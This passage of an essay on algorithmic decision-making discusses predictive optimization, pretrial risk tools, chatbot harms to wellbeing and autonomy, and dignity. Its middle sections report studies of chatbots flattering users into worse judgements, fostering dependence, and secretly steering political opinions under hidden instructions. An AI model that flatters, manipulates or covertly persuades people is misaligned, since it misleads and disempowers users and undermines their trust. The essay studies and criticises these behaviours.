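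| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants | It can reveal the gap, but someone must choose between fairness measures |
| Letting people contest mistakes reduces efficiency | None of the eight systems seemed to offer a satisfactory way to do so | No, because appeals need staff and time |
| People change their behaviour to improve their scores | Borrowers open credit cards they don't need | Partly, by checking whether the inputs still predict the outcome |

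Wang and colleagues think that none of these problems has an easy engineering fix. That seems too pessimistic about the gap between predictions and decisions, since a college can run a trial to see which students benefit from extra teaching. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) also recommends studying the whole intervention instead of the prediction alone. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions about validity to help people decide whether a prediction task is justified. Wang and colleagues accept that methods for testing interventions exist, but point out that a lender may have to wait years to learn who defaulted. A tool that needs new experiments in each setting is also much less appealing.

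Ordinary accuracy tests can be badly misleading. One hospital model associated asthma with a lower risk of readmission because doctors were more likely to send patients with asthma to intensive care. A hospital that trusted the model and gave these patients less care would have removed the reason for their low risk. A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If an employment agency offers a jobseeker no help because it expects her to stay out of work, she may well do so, and the agency will record an accurate prediction. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* warns that building such effects into the model can make its predictions accurate but often still leads to bad outcomes.

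Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems. This is less decisive than it sounds, because they chose systems with especially serious consequences and much of the evidence is circumstantial, such as findings about a similar product. The results are a good reason to question the next system of this kind, but a weaker reason to presume that it will fail. Wang and colleagues may have become a little more cautious too. They wrote in the abstract of the 2023 draft that the concerns make predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", but changed this in the 2024 journal version to "cause it to fail on its own terms".

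### The case for prediction

Defenders reply that some decisions need only a good forecast. In a paper that Wang and colleagues dispute, Kleinberg and others gave the example of carrying an umbrella, which has no effect on whether it rains. They applied the idea to hip and knee replacements, which do little good if the patient dies within a year. They calculated that shifting operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to people at lower risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

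Wang and colleagues object that the model would be wrong about nearly 80% of the people it moved down the list, and that patients differ in how much they want the operation. The defenders' best answer is that all of those operations would go to other patients, so the total benefit could still rise. But this does little for someone in pain who loses her place because of a false prediction, and who might have accepted the risk if the hospital had asked her.

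*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) examines New York City judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. The judges jailed about 10% of defendants who posed almost no risk, and released nearly half of a group whose risk of reoffending or missing court was as high as 80%. In a simulation, letting an algorithm decide reduced detentions by up to 40% without any increase in crime or missed hearings.

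The paper compares the benefits of such a policy with its net cost to the government:

**value for money = ΔW / (ΔE − ΔC)**

Here ΔW is the benefit to the people affected, ΔE is the cost of the algorithm and ΔC is what the government saves. Ludwig and colleagues assume that judges would follow the algorithm only some of the time, and that the city would jail 1,000 fewer people a year. At $34,500 each, the reduction would save $34.5 million. If the algorithm cost less than that, the policy would pay for itself, and economists would call its value for money infinite.

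The savings are uncertain because the $34,500 is a fifth of the average cost of a 115-day stay in jail and, according to the paper, staffing at the city's main jail hardly changed as its population fell sharply. But the 1,000 people would be at home whether or not the city saved any money.

Ludwig's research centre also helped New York build a real tool of this kind. When the researchers ran it on recent data, it recommended release for 83.9% of Black defendants and 83.5% of white defendants. The tool it replaced would have recommended release for 31.7% and 41.1% respectively. A formal evaluation of how judges responded was still in progress when the paper appeared.

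An objection to pretrial jail itself is a weaker objection to this tool, because someone who thinks the practice unjust still has reason to want 1,000 fewer people in jail while it continues. Ludwig and colleagues leave aside whether courts should detain anyone before trial, and they acknowledge that better predictions still leave moral choices to make. The city could use the predictions to jail fewer people, reduce crime, or do some of both.

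Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, are more sceptical. They use the name "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that machines should decide because people do it so badly, and they consider it far too optimistic. The New York figures are reasonable evidence against their view for one decision in one city, but they don't support algorithms in general. Ludwig and colleagues deliberately considered only carefully built algorithms, and say that badly designed ones can be disastrous.

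Even when prediction works, it may not be the best use of money. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study an agency that wants to find the people in greatest need. It can improve its predictions or hire more staff to screen more people. Their simplest mathematical model gives these results for an agency looking for the neediest fifth of a population:

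| Share of people the agency screens | Share of the variation in need that its predictions explain | Share of the neediest fifth it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 44% |
| 20% | 45% | 54% |
| 40% | 25% | 69% |

Here, screening more people helps more than twice as much as improving the predictions, although the agency would also have to compare the costs. Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed a similar pattern. The researchers assume that unnecessary screening does no harm. This may be true of an offer of job training, but it is false of a fraud investigation or a night in jail.

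### How much justification does a purpose need?

Wang and colleagues expect governments to justify their use of prediction more strongly than private firms. They also expect more justification when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, or when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A travel agency needs little justification for predicting who wants a holiday and sending those people advertisements, because a mistake would hardly matter. Pretrial detention needs a strong justification on all four counts. A loan falls in between, since it is an opportunity offered by a private firm, but a refusal can be serious and other lenders may be no more willing.

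These considerations indicate how strong the reasons for a system must be, but people still have to judge whether those reasons are good. Predictive systems can make this harder by limiting which reasons count. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American officials gave priority to categories of people instead of ranking each person's predicted risk of death. Healthcare workers came near the front because they faced more danger and because many people felt they deserved it after months of risking their lives. A model trained to predict deaths would not have accounted for what they deserved. The categories were also simple enough for the public to argue about and plan around. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that categories are cruder than a model's predictions and that well-organised groups can lobby for a better place in the queue.

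## Which harms to wellbeing and autonomy do the metrics miss?

The metrics mostly miss harms that build up over weeks of use, affect every group alike and feel pleasant at the time. A chatbot can make people dependent on it, flatter them into bad decisions or quietly steer their opinions without producing unstable answers or error rates that differ between groups. This may happen even when the chatbot has a respectable purpose, such as keeping lonely people company.

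Researchers have run large experiments on several of these harms since 2025. They have good evidence that flattery changes people's judgement and that AI can out-argue experts, but the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier is mostly correlational.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Suppose a widower called Martin talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening. He enjoys it and feels less lonely, but he has stopped going to his weekly card game and gets upset when the service is down. Whether the chatbot is good for him depends partly on what wellbeing is. Philosophers often sort theories of wellbeing into three groups, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

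According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. A hedonist would add up Martin's pleasant evenings, subtract his distress during outages and compare the result with how he would have felt without the chatbot. On this view, giving up the card game did him no harm if it bored him. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to have friends, not just feel as if they do.

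Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The chatbot gives Martin pleasant conversation, if that is what he wants. But if he wants someone to care about him, and the chatbot doesn't, his desire goes unmet even on evenings when he feels it has been met. Because a product can create the craving it satisfies, many desire theorists count only what a person would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly.

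According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement, and often pleasure. On this view, Martin is worse off without the card game even if he never misses it, because his friends there cared about him. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and Martin may disagree.

The three theories can agree. If talking to the chatbot gave Martin the confidence to ring his sister, all three could count that in its favour. They could also all count it against the chatbot if he stayed up with it every night, no longer enjoyed it and wished he could stop.

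### What autonomy requires

A person can be happy and still have little control over their own life, so autonomy needs separate attention. Most accounts of autonomy include competence, authenticity and some protection from manipulation.

*Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) describes a well-known model that divides competence, the ability to make decisions, into understanding the facts, appreciating the significance of the decision, reasoning consistently and expressing a choice. It also warns about two kinds of over-reliance on AI. People may trust a system too much or grow tired of checking it. They may also have to use it to avoid being excluded from social life.

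Losing a skill doesn't always reduce autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. But someone who can't answer a message from her sister without asking a chatbot what to say has lost a skill that matters much more to running her own life.

Authenticity means that a person's values and choices are their own. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She may know all the facts and care deeply about the forest, but an AI may have subtly pressured her into the view that economic needs come first. It is hard to tell from outside whether that view is her own, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

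Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's influential *Online Manipulation* (2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who persuades appeals openly to another person's capacity to weigh reasons. Someone who manipulates covertly influences the other person's decision, usually by exploiting a weakness. A coerced person knows they have no acceptable alternative.

Suppose the company behind Martin's chatbot wants him to buy a more expensive subscription. It can persuade him by telling him the price and listing the extra features. But it is manipulating him if it secretly waits to make the offer until an evening when his messages suggest he is missing his wife.

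Not everyone agrees that manipulation has to be hidden. A chatbot that begged Martin not to log off would be openly making him feel guilty, and many people would still call that manipulative. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues also mention Noggle's point that manipulation may sometimes increase autonomy, as when a friend tricks a compulsive gambler into missing the last bus to the casino. Still, Susser and his co-authors explain that secrecy matters so much because people can't resist or reconsider an influence they don't know about.

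Their account also requires intent, so it misses harms that nobody intended. Developers often train chatbots partly on users' ratings. If lonely users give higher ratings to replies that keep them talking, the model may learn to exploit loneliness even though nobody at the company planned it. Martin's autonomy could suffer in much the same way without anyone manipulating him.

### How Martin's chatbot could pass the tests

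If a chatbot encourages people to spend less time with their friends, and succeeds equally often with men and women of every age and race, a fairness metric will show no gap.

An explanation can score high on fidelity even if it describes an objectionable tactic. For example, the developer's software might correctly report that the chatbot offered Martin another story because his messages sounded sad and sad users tend to stay for one.

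A robustness test could confirm that the chatbot offers the story just as reliably when Martin makes spelling mistakes, and a data quality check could confirm that the company recorded every thumbs-up correctly. But approval is an imperfect measure of benefit, much as cost was of medical need.

Most tests also score one reply at a time. A tester who saw "Would you like to hear another?" once would have no reason to mark it down, but its effect on Martin depends on how many evenings he has said yes and what he would otherwise have done with them.

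### Loneliness and dependence

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people chatted with one every day for a week, and their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 to about 29 during a chat. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites evidence that an AI companion helped about as much as a human stranger and more than watching YouTube. In another study it cites, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI did, though the human pairs had briefly met in person. It also reports that a companion designed to promote wellness improved college students' wellbeing over six weeks, compared with students who did not have the app.

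These benefits matter, especially to people who have nobody to text. But other trials suggest they may be small or short-lived. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day on either Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or word games. After 21 days they found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, although a trial of that size could easily miss a small effect.

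In a larger trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier, even after the researchers allowed for their initial loneliness. They also socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and had more problems controlling their use. These findings are correlations, even though the trial was randomised, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk. Someone having a bad month may have talked more because of it. The trial's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*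 (2025), lists two research questions that the team registered in advance, and both concern the type of chatbot and the topic, not the amount of use.

The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used a voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4. The voices led people to talk for longer, so adjusting for time partly undoes the random assignment. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the trial, but no group went without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

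In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily engaged had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people in person. The data can't establish that one thing led to the other, although the full title may sound causal because it says that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing "through" lower human interaction. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with others and later wellbeing in the same survey, so people who had lost touch with friends may have then turned to a chatbot. The associations were also weak, and nearly two thirds of the original group did not complete the second survey.

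The best experimental evidence on attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of a language model by adjusting its internal activity, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged users to form a relationship with it. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

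At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew. They also became more interested in having AI companions in future, while feeling less and less understood by the one they had.

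People can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less. A hedonist would increasingly doubt that the warmer versions are good for users, whereas a desire theorist who counted every craving would have to treat each new conversation as a benefit. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks, which is a weaker result than finding harm. Participants' sadness rose, but much of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something that was good for them.

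### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users too much or flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

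Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. On a seven-point scale, the flattered participants rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Even so, they rated the flattering model's replies as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. In another experiment, telling participants that the advice came from a person instead of an AI made no significant difference to its effect on their judgement.

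This is good evidence that flattery changes people's judgement, because the researchers assigned it at random. It is less clear how often the change was harmful. Nobody heard the other side of the 800 real conflicts, and some of the flattered participants may have been right. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, and some may have apologised later.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to have no chatbot. The flattered group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent no less time with others. The most likely reason for the lower satisfaction is that the chatbot made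 them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did, so those people seemed less special.

A loss of 0.19 points is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe the measure as exploratory. But the result is experimental evidence of a harm that Martin would be unlikely to notice or trace to his chatbot, because he might just find that his sister had become harder to talk to.

### When people hand over their judgement

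Sharma and colleagues looked for harm to autonomy in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in December 2025. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper.) They considered people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were false, their value judgements were not authentically their own, or their actions did not fit their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used a language model to identify conversations in which, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion, told users that their partners were "toxic", or wrote all their romantic messages for them.

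Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual damage. In 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, or about 270, most users had sent a message that Claude had drafted or suggested and then regretted it, and some wrote "It wasn't me".

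These counts are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so. The study shows that such conversations happen, but not how much harm Claude caused, because it was observational and had no comparison group. Some of these people might have believed the same conspiracy theory or sent an equally unfortunate message without any help.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up from users more often than average. A developer who relied on those ratings would have counted users as satisfied even when they had just handed an important decision to the AI.

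Some families have alleged much worse harms. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company released it without adequate safeguards. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. A lawsuit is not evidence of how often such harms occur.

### Open persuasion

AI can now change people's minds better than expert humans can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how strongly they agreed with a British policy proposal, had them discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and then asked again. The table gives the average change towards the persuader's side, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

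| Persuader | Change on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

In a later experiment, the AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. In another, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

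The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were false.

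Giving someone arguments is ordinary persuasion, and doing it skillfully isn't wrong. But competence includes being able to weigh what one hears, and few people could weigh the AI's roughly 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes. A campaign that deliberately included false claims would be manipulating people by Susser et al.'s standard. If the AI made the same false claims without anyone intending it, that would not be manipulation, but people would still be making up their minds based on falsehoods.

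When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

### Hidden persuasion

The people in those experiments had signed up for a conversation in which somebody might try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during everyday use. First, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting to know a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.

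The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a vote. Other participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people using the secretly instructed version never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. The argument also had little effect on people who did see it, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Velez and colleagues estimate the effect on them at 0.068 standard deviations.

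Users also rated the secretly instructed chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this could lose customers. But the researchers deliberately kept the instructions mild, and a company could use stronger instructions or train a more persuasive model. They also point out that even an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

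The experiment suggests that one hidden instruction has a limited effect on opinion, but it is less reassuring about autonomy, because manipulation can wrong someone even when it fails. If a company secretly instructed Martin's chatbot to change his politics, he would have a complaint even if his vote stayed the same. A fairness test could easily miss this manipulation. The researchers' chatbot argued against both supporters and opponents of basic income, so its replies might have looked balanced on average while it was working against nearly every user.

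### Is it paternalistic to protect people?

Martin may say that his evenings are nobody else's business. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may not force an adult to do something just because it would be good for him. Many people would apply this to chatbots. If adults may drink, gamble and watch television all weekend, they may presumably also talk to a chatbot that flatters them.

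Users' own choices partly support this objection. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to keep using the flattering one. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings for disempowering conversations could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. They also warn that an AI which replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering the user, even if it is meant to help. A chatbot that kept telling Martin to ring his friends could disempower him in this way.

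A choice deserves less deference if the person didn't know what they were choosing. Mill thought it acceptable to stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since he presumably didn't want to fall into the river. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. The 500 people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose between unlabelled chatbots and weren't told that one had been set up to agree with them. Some would probably have chosen it anyway, and a company could test this by offering the same chatbot with an accurate label.

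People's preferences can also depend on how they are asked. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users preferred a model's original replies to those of a retrained version when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version's replies more often, though not clearly more than half the time. This modest evidence suggests that a developer could respect users' choices and still ask for more than an instant reaction.

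Many protections don't restrict users. A ban on secret instructions to change people's politics would limit what the company could do to Martin without taking away anything he had chosen, so the charge of paternalism hardly applies. The charge is also weaker for protections for children, because they are still developing the competence that gives us reason to defer to adults' choices.

Dependence is the hardest case. A compulsory limit on Martin's nightly use would interfere with something he enjoys, and if the company cut him off after half an hour, he might spend the rest of the evening alone. The evidence that heavy use harms adults like him is only correlational. It seems reasonable for the company to tell him what researchers have found and let him set his own limit.

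## What does dignity require beyond good results?

Dignity requires an organisation to treat each person as someone whose consent, circumstances and objections matter, even when ignoring them would produce equally good results. Philosophers have explained dignity as the worth of a being who can reason and choose, as a high rank that everyone shares, and as everyone's equal authority to make demands of others. Each account would rule out some things that an accurate and fair system could do. Critics reply that the word is too vague to settle anything, and that human officials humiliate people too.

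### Using people as means

Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity (1785) requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "never merely as a means, but also always as an end". *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (Mougan and Brand, 2023) illustrates the formula with Kant's example of someone who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. The lender can't agree to the plan, because it works only if he doesn't know about it.

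Kant's principle allows people to use each other as means, provided they don't treat each other merely as means. A bank uses its borrowers to make money and they use the bank to buy houses, which wrongs nobody if both sides know the terms. But suppose the bank, to learn whether the people it normally refuses would have repaid, lends to 500 applicants whom its model expects to default, without telling them why. It chooses them in equal proportions from every group, and the new data makes the model more accurate for all later applicants. A Kantian would still object, even if later applicants gained more than the 500 lost, because the bank let people take on debts they probably couldn't repay in order to learn from their defaults. Most of the objection would disappear if the bank explained the experiment, promised to write off the debts of anyone who defaulted and let people decline.

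*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) cites a 2006 case in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. Shooting down the plane might have saved more people on the ground than it killed, but the court held that the state would be treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights.

Mougan and Brand argue that fairness metrics are mostly utilitarian, meaning that they aim at the greatest total benefit. This is only partly right, since a rule that equalises error rates can reduce the total, as levelling down shows. Their objection to adding up benefits across people is stronger. If a policy helps Adam more than it hurts Eve, the total rises even though Eve is worse off. Similarly, having the same 10% wrongful refusal rate in every group doesn't make up for the harm to someone who is wrongly refused.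 Kant's formula can't sensibly require a bank to avoid all mistakes, since no lender can, but it could require the bank to have a justification for its rule that it could give to each person it wrongly refuses.

### Rank and standing

"Dignity" used to mean rank, so a king had a different dignity from a bishop. Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, argues that the modern idea of dignity gives everyone a high rank like the one nobles once held. A rank is a set of rights and powers. A judge's rank includes the power to decide cases, protection against contempt of court and, under the Polish constitution, pay that suits the office. Human dignity likewise includes specific protections, such as the ban on degrading treatment, but it is more than any one of them.

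On Waldron's account, every applicant has the rank of a duke. A bank that turned down a duke would probably write to him politely and have a manager ready to hear his complaint, so on this account it owes every rejected applicant the same. A bank that gave wealthy customers a personal adviser and everyone else an automated form would be ranking people, even if both routes were equally accurate. Giving everyone the automated form would restore equality, but it would be another case of levelling down, because the shared rank is meant to be high.

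In *Dignity*, a review of a book by Michael Rosen in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Darwall describes a person's dignity as a kind of standing, an authority equal to everyone else's to make claims and hold others accountable. He illustrates this with Nowheresville, an imaginary place he borrows from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Its residents accept all the usual moral duties, including a duty not to torture, but nobody there can claim anything as a right. A victim can see that someone has broken a rule, but has no authority to demand that the wrongdoer stop, to seek compensation or to forgive.

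A bank in Nowheresville could have an accurate, fair and robust model and staff who follow every rule, but accept no questions or complaints. Applicants would receive everything the rules promise them, but they couldn't hold the bank to its rules or make it defend them. Darwall's account therefore requires that people be able to demand reasons, dispute them and get redress from someone with the power to provide it. A right to explanation secures only part of this, because a person can receive excellent reasons and still have nobody to dispute them with.

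### Judging people by their group

Many people also think it is demeaning to judge someone only as a member of a statistical class. *A human right to assisted dying* describes how a researcher named Mann listed reducing people to members of a group as a violation of dignity, alongside rape, a slap in the face and a doctor's failure to make eye contact.

A ban on generalising would be impossible to follow. A loan officer who has known an applicant for 20 years still relies on how people with similar habits tend to behave. Huq points out that an algorithm can consider individual evidence, and that a human may use only averages. Seat-belt laws are also based on evidence about populations, and few drivers feel degraded by them.

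Huq finds more merit in a narrower objection from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen turns out to have been another colour, the owner was just unlucky, but something may be wrong with the friend's eyesight. Her belief depended on what the screen was showing, whereas the owner would have believed it was blue whatever it showed.

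The difference matters when an organisation accuses someone. Suppose 90 of every 100 benefit claimants with a certain pattern of bank transfers are cheating, and the government fines all 100. The fines are 90% accurate, but claimants with the pattern are fined whether or not they cheat, so the fines are a poor deterrent. Huq doubts that poor deterrence gives individuals a complaint, because deterrence is the state's interest. That seems wrong about the ten honest claimants, who can object that the government punished them without any evidence of what they themselves had done.

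A bank that refuses a loan because the applicant has a 90% risk of default does not accuse the applicant of anything, and Huq notes that most government uses of machine learning are predictions of this kind. Statistics may therefore be a good enough reason to refuse a loan or, as in Amsterdam, to select a file for a closer look, but they are a bad basis for a fine.

### A correct refusal

Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious employee looked into it. Most of what was wrong here was the error itself, so the case doesn't help much in judging whether dignity requires anything beyond good results. A decision made without a mistake would be a better test.

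Suppose that Ruth applies for a subsidised flat, and the housing agency uses a model to predict which applicants will fall behind with the rent. Of every 100 applicants with her score, 70 would fall behind. The model's error rates are the same for every group, Ruth's records are correct, and she would have fallen behind. The agency refuses her automatically and accurately tells her that the reasons are her irregular income and low savings.

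Ruth replies that her income is irregular because she is caring for her dying mother, and that she will soon return to full-time work. The prediction was right, since she would have missed several payments. She objects to the rule that people in temporary trouble should lose their chance of subsidised housing. The agency could add her circumstances to the model as a missing input, but greater accuracy would not answer her objection.

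Next, suppose the agency offers an appeal. If Ruth can only correct mistakes in her data, she will lose, because her data has none. But if she can argue for an exception before someone with the power to grant one, most of her complaint disappears even if that person listens carefully and still says no, so the wrong was mainly the lack of a hearing.

On Darwall's account, Ruth is entitled to make the agency defend its rule to her. This gives the agency a reason to pay for appeals even if they rarely change the result and don't make its predictions more accurate. Someone who cared only about results could defend the appeals by saying that people feel better after a hearing, but Ruth's entitlement is a stronger reason. Dignity therefore still matters to the argument, even if, as a sceptic could say, the agency only needs a better appeals process.

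The hearing might not need a human listener. A language model can now read Ruth's letter and consider a circumstance nobody planned for, and the agency could let it grant exceptions. But Ruth could not hold the model to account, so an official would still have to answer for its decisions.

### Do people feel dehumanised?

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about 15 fictional cases each. In every case a computer had decided against someone, for instance by refusing a loan or a promotion, raising a car insurance premium or freezing a bank account. The title comes from a participant who complained that a decision ignored a man's actual ability. Another said there was "no sense of negotiation", and a third called the system "rude".

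Other participants had no such objection. One accepted that young men should pay more for car insurance because they have more accidents, and doubted that anyone could morally judge a computer that only does what people tell it to.

Binns and colleagues then tested different explanations online. Among 325 people who each saw one style of explanation, or none, the style made little difference to how just the decisions seemed. Another 65 people compared several styles for the same decision and tended to give the lowest ratings to explanations based on a similar past case. In one example, the insurer tells a driver called Sarah about Claire, a customer with a similar record who later had an accident. This fits the complaint about judging people by their group, since Sarah might reasonably ask what Claire's accident has to do with her.

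All these decisions were hypothetical, and none came from a human, so the study can't establish that people would have felt better about a human refusal. The online surveys also left out questions about respectful treatment, because people had found them hard to apply to a computer, so the evidence about dignity comes mainly from the remarks of 19 people.

Later experiments compared human and machine decisions. Newman, Fast and Harmon reported in 2020 that people considered personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them than when a human made the same ones, because they assumed that the algorithm had overlooked qualities and circumstances that are hard to quantify. In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), Bankins and colleagues varied both the decision-maker and the result. People generally felt that humans treated them with more respect, but they also felt more respected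 when the decision went their way. On some measures they preferred a favorable decision from an AI to an unfavorable one from a human, so some of what people describe as indignity may be disappointment with the result.

Huq suggests that the wish for a human decision-maker may be just a habit, and that today's children may grow up finding automated decisions ordinary. Huq may well be right about how people will feel, but people can get used to treatment that wrongs them. A resident of Nowheresville who had never heard of rights would not miss them. Surveys of feelings are useful evidence of humiliation but weaker evidence about standing.

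### A religious statement of the position

The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives a religious version of the argument in a formal letter of Catholic teaching on protecting the human person in the age of AI. The pope signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the treatment of industrial workers.

In paragraphs 102 to 107, Leo XIV argues that tools embody choices in what they measure and what they ignore. For example, the designers of the American health-care algorithm chose to measure spending and so ignored illness that nobody had paid to treat. Leo also argues that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide its morality. Suppose a company built a chatbot whose moral advice almost everyone agreed with. Its users would benefit, but they would have no say if the company later changed the advice. Their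 position would be much like that of the bank's customers in Nowheresville.

Neither point depends on religious belief, although their foundation does. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* that in the Christian tradition people have dignity because God created them in his image, whereas Kant based it on their capacity for reason and moral choice. The Christian account covers newborn babies and people with advanced dementia more easily than Kant's does. Its disadvantage is that many people don't share the belief it starts from.

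### Is dignity a useless concept?

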